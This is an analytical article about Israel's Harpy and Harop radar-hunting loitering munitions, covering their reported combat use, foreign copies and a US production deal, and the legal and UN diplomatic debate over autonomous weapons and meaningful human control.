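On 10 May 2018 Israel destroyed a Syrian Pantsir, a truck that carries anti-aircraft missiles, guns and a radar. The Israeli military released video from the weapon's camera as it closed on the vehicle. Several accounts credit a Harop, but some Israeli missiles also send back video, so the footage confirms the hit without identifying the weapon. The camera does rule out the original Harpy, which carries only a radar seeker, and makes it likely that a person could see the target. One report claimed that the Pantsir was unarmed at the time. If so, the strike is poor evidence of how a Harop performs against a working air defence.

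Israel attacked Syrian warships in port on 9 December 2024, the day after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. Jaime Karremann of the Dutch site Marineschepen.nl reported that the Israeli navy had used Harops. The damage to the fleet is well established, but the navy also had missiles, and it is unknown how many ships the Harops hit. Moored ships are easy to choose in advance, so people very probably selected these targets, either from earlier intelligence or on live video.

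Iran relies on large radars to defend its nuclear and military sites, which makes it an obvious target for the Harpy or the Harop. It has not been publicly established whether Israel used either weapon there in 2025 or 2026.

### India's strikes on Pakistan

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days after a militant attack in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 8 May India said it had attacked air-defence radars and systems at several places in Pakistan and had neutralised one at Lahore. Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops. The Express Tribune reported that Pakistani security sources put the total at 77 Indian drones the next day.

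Both sides could be partly right. Pakistan acknowledged that one drone had reached a military target near Lahore and wounded four soldiers. This lends some support to the Indian claim but does not show that a radar was destroyed. Wreckage can help identify the weapon but is poor evidence of whether the attack succeeded, because a Harop is destroyed whether it is shot down, hits its target or misses. The figure of 77 covers Indian drones in general. If all of them had been Harops, India would have used nearly half of a reported stock of about 164 within days.

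Whether people chose the targets depends partly on which weapon India launched, since it owns both the Harpy and the Harop. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop* reports that India and Azerbaijan recently used IAI's systems in battle, but does not distinguish the Harpy from the Harop. A Harop operator could have picked out a radar on video, whereas a Harpy crew would have chosen only the area and the type of radar. A Harpy strike would be a rare combat example of the attack that critics of autonomous weapons have in mind, but the public evidence points mainly to Harops.

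### Copies and lookalikes

Several countries now have weapons that resemble the Harpy or Harop. Some are probably copies, but others may look similar because their designers faced the same problem. The German Drone Anti-Radar (DAR), which Dornier developed in the 1980s, is a useful comparison.

| Weapon | Length | Wingspan | Top speed | Reported endurance or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | 2.7 m | 2.1 m | 185 km/h | 2.5 hours of searching |
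| DAR (Germany) | 2.3 m | 2.0 m | 250 km/h | 3 hours |
| Chien Hsiang (Taiwan) | 1.2 m | 2.0 m | 185 km/h | 1,000 km |

Like the Harpy, the DAR had a delta wing, a rear propeller and a launch container on a truck. Its crew would have loaded the characteristics of enemy radars before launch. The wing and propeller layout is practical because a short, broad wing fits into a box and a rear propeller leaves the nose free for the seeker. The resemblance alone therefore does not prove that one team copied the other.

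The Harpy and the DAR may have been invented independently. West Germany began work on the DAR with the United States in the early 1980s. Israel reportedly bought the development documents after Germany cancelled the project in 1994, but the Harpy had already flown in 1989. Defense Update's account of an earlier German-Israeli project, if correct, would make independent invention less clear. The job did not require their similar shape, since America's Tacit Rainbow was meant to do the same job and was a jet-powered missile. Some writers also trace Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone to the DAR. The two have similar outlines, but a standard Shahed flies to coordinates that people have programmed, while the DAR was meant to search for its own target.

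China's ASN-301, shown publicly in 2017, is the most likely copy of the Harpy. Like the Harpy, it is a radar-hunting munition with a delta wing, a rear propeller and truck-mounted canisters, and its published size and weight are close to the Harpy's. China had Harpys to copy from, having received at least 50 in the 1990s by SIPRI's estimate. Working examples would have been especially valuable because the seeker is the hard part to develop. Germany never developed a viable one for the DAR, and Tacit Rainbow had similar trouble. However, the evidence for copying is limited to opportunity and resemblance. Outsiders have not published a comparison of the two seekers, so China may have copied the airframe and designed the electronics itself.

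It is less clear whether Taiwan's Chien Hsiang was derived from the Harpy. Its developer, the state-run National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, exhibited it in 2017 and calls any likeness coincidental. The weapon has almost the same wingspan as the Harpy and the same published top speed, but it is less than half as long. If the unconfirmed report of an Israeli sale to Taiwan is true, its engineers had a model to work from, but they may have adopted a known idea and designed their own aircraft. Some reports give the Chien Hsiang a loitering time of 100 hours, which cannot be right if its range is 1,000 kilometres, because at top speed it would cover that distance in about five and a half hours.

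Both sides of the Taiwan Strait have acquired anti-radar drones. In 2019 Taiwan announced a five-year programme worth NT$80 billion (about $2.5 billion) to build up a force of them. One trailer carries 12 launch boxes. Taiwan has also displayed a version with a camera under the nose.

### North Korea's version of the Harop

North Korea copied the Harop's appearance more openly. State media published pictures of two new attack drones after the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, visited a drone institute on 24 August 2024. Although the pictures were blurred, TWZ's *North Korea Unveils Clones of Israeli Kamikaze Drones* found that one looked virtually identical to the Harop, including its small front wings and rear fins. Similar design requirements might explain a delta wing, but they are much less likely to explain so many matching details.

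The design could have reached North Korea by several routes, none of them documented. Fenix Insight's *North Korean one-way attack uncrewed aerial vehicles* connects the design with the Omid, an Iranian copy of the Harop. JNS's *North Korea's new suicide drones closely resemble Israeli models* cites an AFP report that the technology may have passed from Iran to Russia and then to North Korea. TWZ adds that Iran could have recovered a Harop, or that North Korean hackers could have stolen the plans.

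A drone that looks like the Harop does not necessarily work like it. Experts cited in GBP's *North Korean kamikaze UAVs based on Israeli ones, claim experts* said that North Korea chooses to copy existing shapes, and judged its version of the Harop not yet operational. North Korean media reported that the drones had followed preset routes and "correctly identified and destroyed the designated targets". TWZ thought this might mean that the drones had a basic ability to detect radar signals or recognise a target by sight. It could equally mean that people had entered the targets' locations beforehand.

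Production has since become the larger concern. Kim ordered mass production of attack drones in November 2024 (DW, *North Korea orders mass production of suicide drones*, 2024). He toured munitions factories on 16–18 September 2026 and called for more artificial intelligence in weapons. State photographs of the visits showed rows of Harop-like aircraft, dozens of them according to an analysis cited in Eichner's *Inspired by Israel?* (2026). Newdick and Rogoway's *Highlights From North Korea's Drone-A-Palooza* (2026) covered a further display of attack and loitering drones in October, and Army Recognition's *North Korea's Harop-Like Loitering Munition Demonstration Reveals New Clues* (2026) noted an open launcher that raises concerns about massed strikes. The factory photographs are reasonable evidence that North Korea can build the airframe in quantity, but they do not show whether it has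 a working radar seeker or a video link to an operator.

### An American manufacturer

The United States once suspended joint projects with Israel over China's Harpys, but may now buy the weapon. On 9 June 2026, IAI and Palladyne AI, an American defence technology company, announced an agreement to make the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the US military and market them to it. Palladyne will adapt the weapons to American requirements and manufacture components and subsystems in the United States, according to The Jerusalem Post. IAI will supply engineering support and other key subsystems. *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI's HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems* (Singsit, 2026) reports the same division of work.

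Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, said the partnership would deliver weapons much faster than a new development programme would. He contrasted them with the cheap Shahed: "These are not the cheapest throw-away drones". IAI's chairman, Boaz Levy, called the technology "combat-proven", a claim that the public record supports much better for the Harop than for the Harpy. The companies did not announce a Pentagon order or indicate whether American versions would keep the Harpy's ability to attack without an operator's approval.

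## What scholars, campaigners and governments argue from the Harpy

The Harpy is more prominent in legal and diplomatic argument than in any documented war. Writers on autonomous weapons needed an example that armed forces had bought, and for years they had few others.

### From forerunner to standard example

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. The report mentioned the Harpy among existing aircraft with varying degrees of autonomy, as a forerunner of such weapons. But the report's own category of "human-out-of-the-loop" weapons, which select targets and use force without human input, describes a Harpy attack fairly well.

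In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, listed the Harpy among a few existing systems. He called it a "fire-and-forget" autonomous weapon that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters, and asked governments to halt work on lethal autonomous robots while experts considered rules for them. In a 2014 essay, Scharre used the Harpy to distinguish a person who chooses a target from one who chooses only an area.

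The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof went further in 2015, arguing in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that armed forces already had autonomous weapons, including the Harpy. Two years later, SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* found that loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets autonomously. Its few examples were all Israeli and included the Harop, even though the Harop has an operator. SIPRI added that people set the search time, search area and target category in advance. In 2018, Scharre's *Army of None* introduced the Harpy to general readers.

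A ban on autonomous weapons would stop something new if the Harpy is only a forerunner of them. If the Harpy already is one, a ban without exceptions would take a working weapon away from Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, whose governments would have to agree to give it up.

### Evidence of lawful use, or of falling standards?

Crootof and other lawyers who oppose a complete ban cite weapons like the Harpy to argue that an autonomous weapon can be lawful if its users sufficiently restrict what it attacks and where. A radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles is a military object, its signal is distinctive, and in a desert or at sea there may be no civilians near it. States have owned weapons like the Harpy for decades without other states calling them illegal.

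That last point is weaker than it sounds, because no published account of a Harpy attack in war is detailed enough for a lawyer to examine, so governments have had little to object to. The argument supports the claim that a Harpy could be used lawfully, but doesn't establish that anyone has done so.

Bode and Watts see the same silence as the problem. They argue that states set standards through what they build, buy and use as well as through treaties. If armed forces keep fielding weapons that give people a smaller role, and nobody protests, that role becomes normal before diplomats have agreed on what "meaningful human control" requires. This disputed standard holds that people must keep enough understanding of, and power over, each use of force. In an earlier study of air-defence systems, *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they found that operators often had too little time or information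 to do more than approve what the machine proposed.

Their 2023 study applied the idea to loitering munitions. They used public sources to catalogue 24 models, recording what each could do and what its maker said about the operator's role. They also examined how such weapons had been used in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Besides doubting operators' control, they reported a shift towards attacking people and fighting in populated areas. They recommended that states have a person assess each target in real time, limit how long and over what area the weapons operate, and ban machine learning in targeting.

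The study is weak evidence that standards have *fallen*. Its catalogue is built largely from manufacturers' claims, which can't show how often operators reject a target, and there is no earlier measurement for comparison. The three wars were prominent and may not be typical.

The evidence for Bode and Watts's account is mixed. The US government apparently said nothing in 2005 about the Harpy's lack of an operator, which fits the account well. But IAI then gave the Harop an operator, and says that one can stop a Mini Harpy. If the Harpy had made unsupervised attack normal, IAI would have had less reason to advertise human control over the later weapons. However, IAI also still sells the Harpy NG, which searches for much longer than the original.

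### Why so few states built one

Scharre is puzzled by how rare weapons that find their own targets are. The Harpy's technology dates from the 1980s, and the US Navy had a comparable weapon in the same decade, a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. The Navy retired it in the 1990s without firing it in war. If such weapons were as useful as some people fear, more armed forces should have bought them by now.

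One explanation is that officers dislike launching a weapon when they don't know what it will hit. Another is that they don't need one, because a munition that can't return is an expensive way to search an area that may be empty. Scharre's evidence doesn't decide between these explanations, which lead to different forecasts. The officers' reluctance might last, but the lack of need would end once the weapons became cheap or a searching aircraft could return and land.

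A third possibility is that radars are unusually easy targets for a machine. Unlike a tank or a soldier, a radar emits an identifiable signal whenever it operates. Software that could pick a tank or a soldier out of a cluttered landscape barely existed when IAI designed the Harpy. The weapon's rarity would then be very weak evidence of how armed forces will behave now that image recognition is cheap. China and Taiwan have both developed their own radar-hunting munitions, so there seems to be demand for such weapons where targets are easy to identify.

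### A radar beside a hospital

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is easiest to apply to the Harpy using an example. Suppose a commander launches a Harpy at noon towards a valley where an enemy missile battery has been operating. At 12:40 the battery's crew park their radar truck beside a hospital. At 1:30 they switch on the radar, and the Harpy dives at the truck because the signal matches its loaded target profile.

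The radar is a lawful target. Its crew probably broke the law by parking it near civilians, since each side must avoid doing so with military objects where feasible. The attacker still has two other duties. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

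The seeker measures a radio signal, which carries no information about patients in the next building, so nobody weighs the hospital against the radar at 1:30. The commander did the only weighing at noon, when choosing the area and the time, and the legal test would be what a reasonable person could have expected then. If the valley looked empty, the launch may have been lawful even though it ended badly. The same launch would be much harder to defend if the valley contained a town and the enemy was known to move its radars among buildings.

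A defender of the Harpy can point out that an artillery crew can't recall a shell either. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, before much can change, while a Harpy may dive more than two hours after launch. A critic can add that IAI sells a similar aircraft with a camera and an abort command, so a commander who owns both has to explain choosing the one that nobody can stop. The commander may have a reason, such as enemy jamming of the video link, but no such reason would protect the people in the hospital, and the commander would have to consider that before launch.

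If the seeker can locate a radar precisely enough, a crew could in principle reduce the danger by programming the Harpy not to dive near a listed hospital. This wouldn't protect a clinic that opened last week or a bus, because neither would be on the list.

### The Red Cross's limits

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, banning those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and limiting the rest. The ban on targeting people would probably not cover the Harpy, which is built to hit objects, although it may well kill a radar's crew. Whether its effects are predictable enough depends on where its operators send it. If neither ban covered it, the proposed limits would still apply.

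| Proposed limit | Does the Harpy meet it? |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | Probably, if the profile contains only military radars |
| Limited duration | Unclear: the Red Cross set no number of hours, and the NG can fly for nine |
| Limited area and scale | Depends on the area the crew choose; each weapon attacks once |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Depends entirely on where and when the commander launches it |
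| Human supervision, with time to intervene or deactivate | No, as IAI describes the weapon |

Airport, weather and ship radars also transmit within the Harpy's frequency range, so its seeker can receive their signals. Only the parameters in its loaded target profile keep it from diving on these radars.

The Harpy most clearly fails the Red Cross's limit on supervision, because of its design. A careful commander can choose a small area of empty sea, but can't add a way to stop the attack. A treaty that adopted all of the Red Cross's limits would therefore require IAI to change the Harpy, or its customers to stop using it.

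### Campaigners and the manufacturer

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that belongs to the Stop Killer Robots coalition, has criticised companies as well as governments. Its 2019 report *Slippery Slope* examined arms makers whose products were becoming more autonomous and placed IAI among the companies of high concern, partly because of its loitering munitions. PAX wanted such firms to commit publicly to keeping people in control of attacks. IAI does not appear to have replied in public. In its brochures, it promises a "man-in-the-loop" for the Harop but not for the Harpy, which falls well short of a company-wide policy.

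### Israel's position

Governments have discussed these weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. Israel is a member and owns Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the Harpy. Israel's reasons for its positions can't be inferred from that ownership, and several governments with no stake in IAI hold similar positions.

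In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Israel argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient to govern any future use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict. It wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, where military powers take part and decisions need consensus, and warned that outside initiatives could fragment the discussion. It also insisted that the discussion cover only *lethal* autonomous weapons.

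In the passage of its submission most important for the Harpy, Israel wrote that "there is no requirement under international law that refers to 'human control'". It regards control as one possible means of obeying the law, with no legal standing of its own. Israel added that judging a weapon's legality requires knowing the setting and the type of human input as well as the weapon's capabilities. The hospital case supports this point, because the same Harpy could be lawful over open water and unlawful over a town. But outsiders can then judge a launch only if they learn what the commander knew, which armed forces rarely publish.

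Israel (2019) had earlier told the expert group that human judgement "will always be an integral part" of any process involving autonomous weapons. The Harpy is compatible with that statement only if human judgement before launch is enough, and most of the argument about meaningful human control is over that question.

At the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over objections, Israel abstained on resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then voted against one in 2025. The Assembly's disarmament committee adopted the first in November 2023 by 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Computer Weekly lists Israel among the abstainers. Israel abstained again on the 2024 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). That resolution had passed the committee by 161 to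 3 with 13 abstentions. The committee adopted a third resolution in November 2025 by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Israel voted against it, along with the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. In 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

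### How the draft text would treat a Harpy

From 2024 the expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft of what an international agreement might contain. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It clarifies that a weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, as a Harpy crew does, or if its users aim it at objects and nobody dies. Israel's insistence on the word "lethal" would therefore not exclude a radar-hunting weapon such as the Harpy.

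The December draft would have restricted use of the Harpy without banning it outright. It would have prohibited any use in which the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires, which could well cover a launch over a town with mobile radars. Under the draft, states should also limit target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, and keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, all of which a cautious crew could do with a Harpy.

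The draft took a looser position than the Red Cross on stopping an attack. It called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that can destroy or disable themselves. A Harpy that blew itself up after finding no target could satisfy that wording even though nobody could call it back.

The group finished its work on 4 September 2026, and that day its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how to read the characterisation, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He distinguished cases in which people have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, from cases in which they give the weapon a category and it determines which objects in that category to attack. He said the characterisation still covers weapons of the second kind. This is very close to Scharre's distinction between a pilot who has seen a column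 of tanks and a crew that launches a Harpy at whatever matching radar appears.

The chair also said that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. That could matter more for the Harop, because some Harops reportedly can home in on radars without an operator's approval. If they can, the characterisation would seem to cover them even if their owners always use an operator. If they can't, it doesn't cover the Harop as IAI sells it.

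The group adopted its report by consensus that evening, after late cuts. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from only the day before. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said the final text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and no longer recognised the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Losing that prohibition probably mattered most for the Harpy, because it was the part of the December draft most likely to forbid a launch near a hospital.

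The final text kept a requirement for control and human judgement. Italy's delegate described these as exercised "directly or indirectly", and a government could argue that a Harpy crew exercises them indirectly by choosing the profile and the area. Turkey, which owns Harpys, had already said that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Colombia wanted future work to include the chair's statement about categories of target. Including it would make it harder to argue that the Harpy falls outside the subject.

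The other three foreign buyers in SIPRI's register also spoke at the follow-up meeting. South Korea wanted to continue discussions in the CCW, India warned against stigmatising new technology, and China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. None of them called for a binding treaty there, and Turkey had said that the group's work should not become the basis for one.

### The November compromise

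Support for a treaty grew quickly before the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, over 70 had done so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). When the conference met, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

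The CCW works by consensus, so the majority could not outvote them. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with an agreement to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch's Verity Coyle called the outcome "disappointing".

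Thoni said that the coming work should settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation. Under the December 2025 text, the Harpy would be regulated rather than forbidden, and its owners could keep using it if they chose the place and time carefully enough. If a treaty required that someone be able to stop each attack, they could keep using it only if IAI gave it a way to receive an order to stop.
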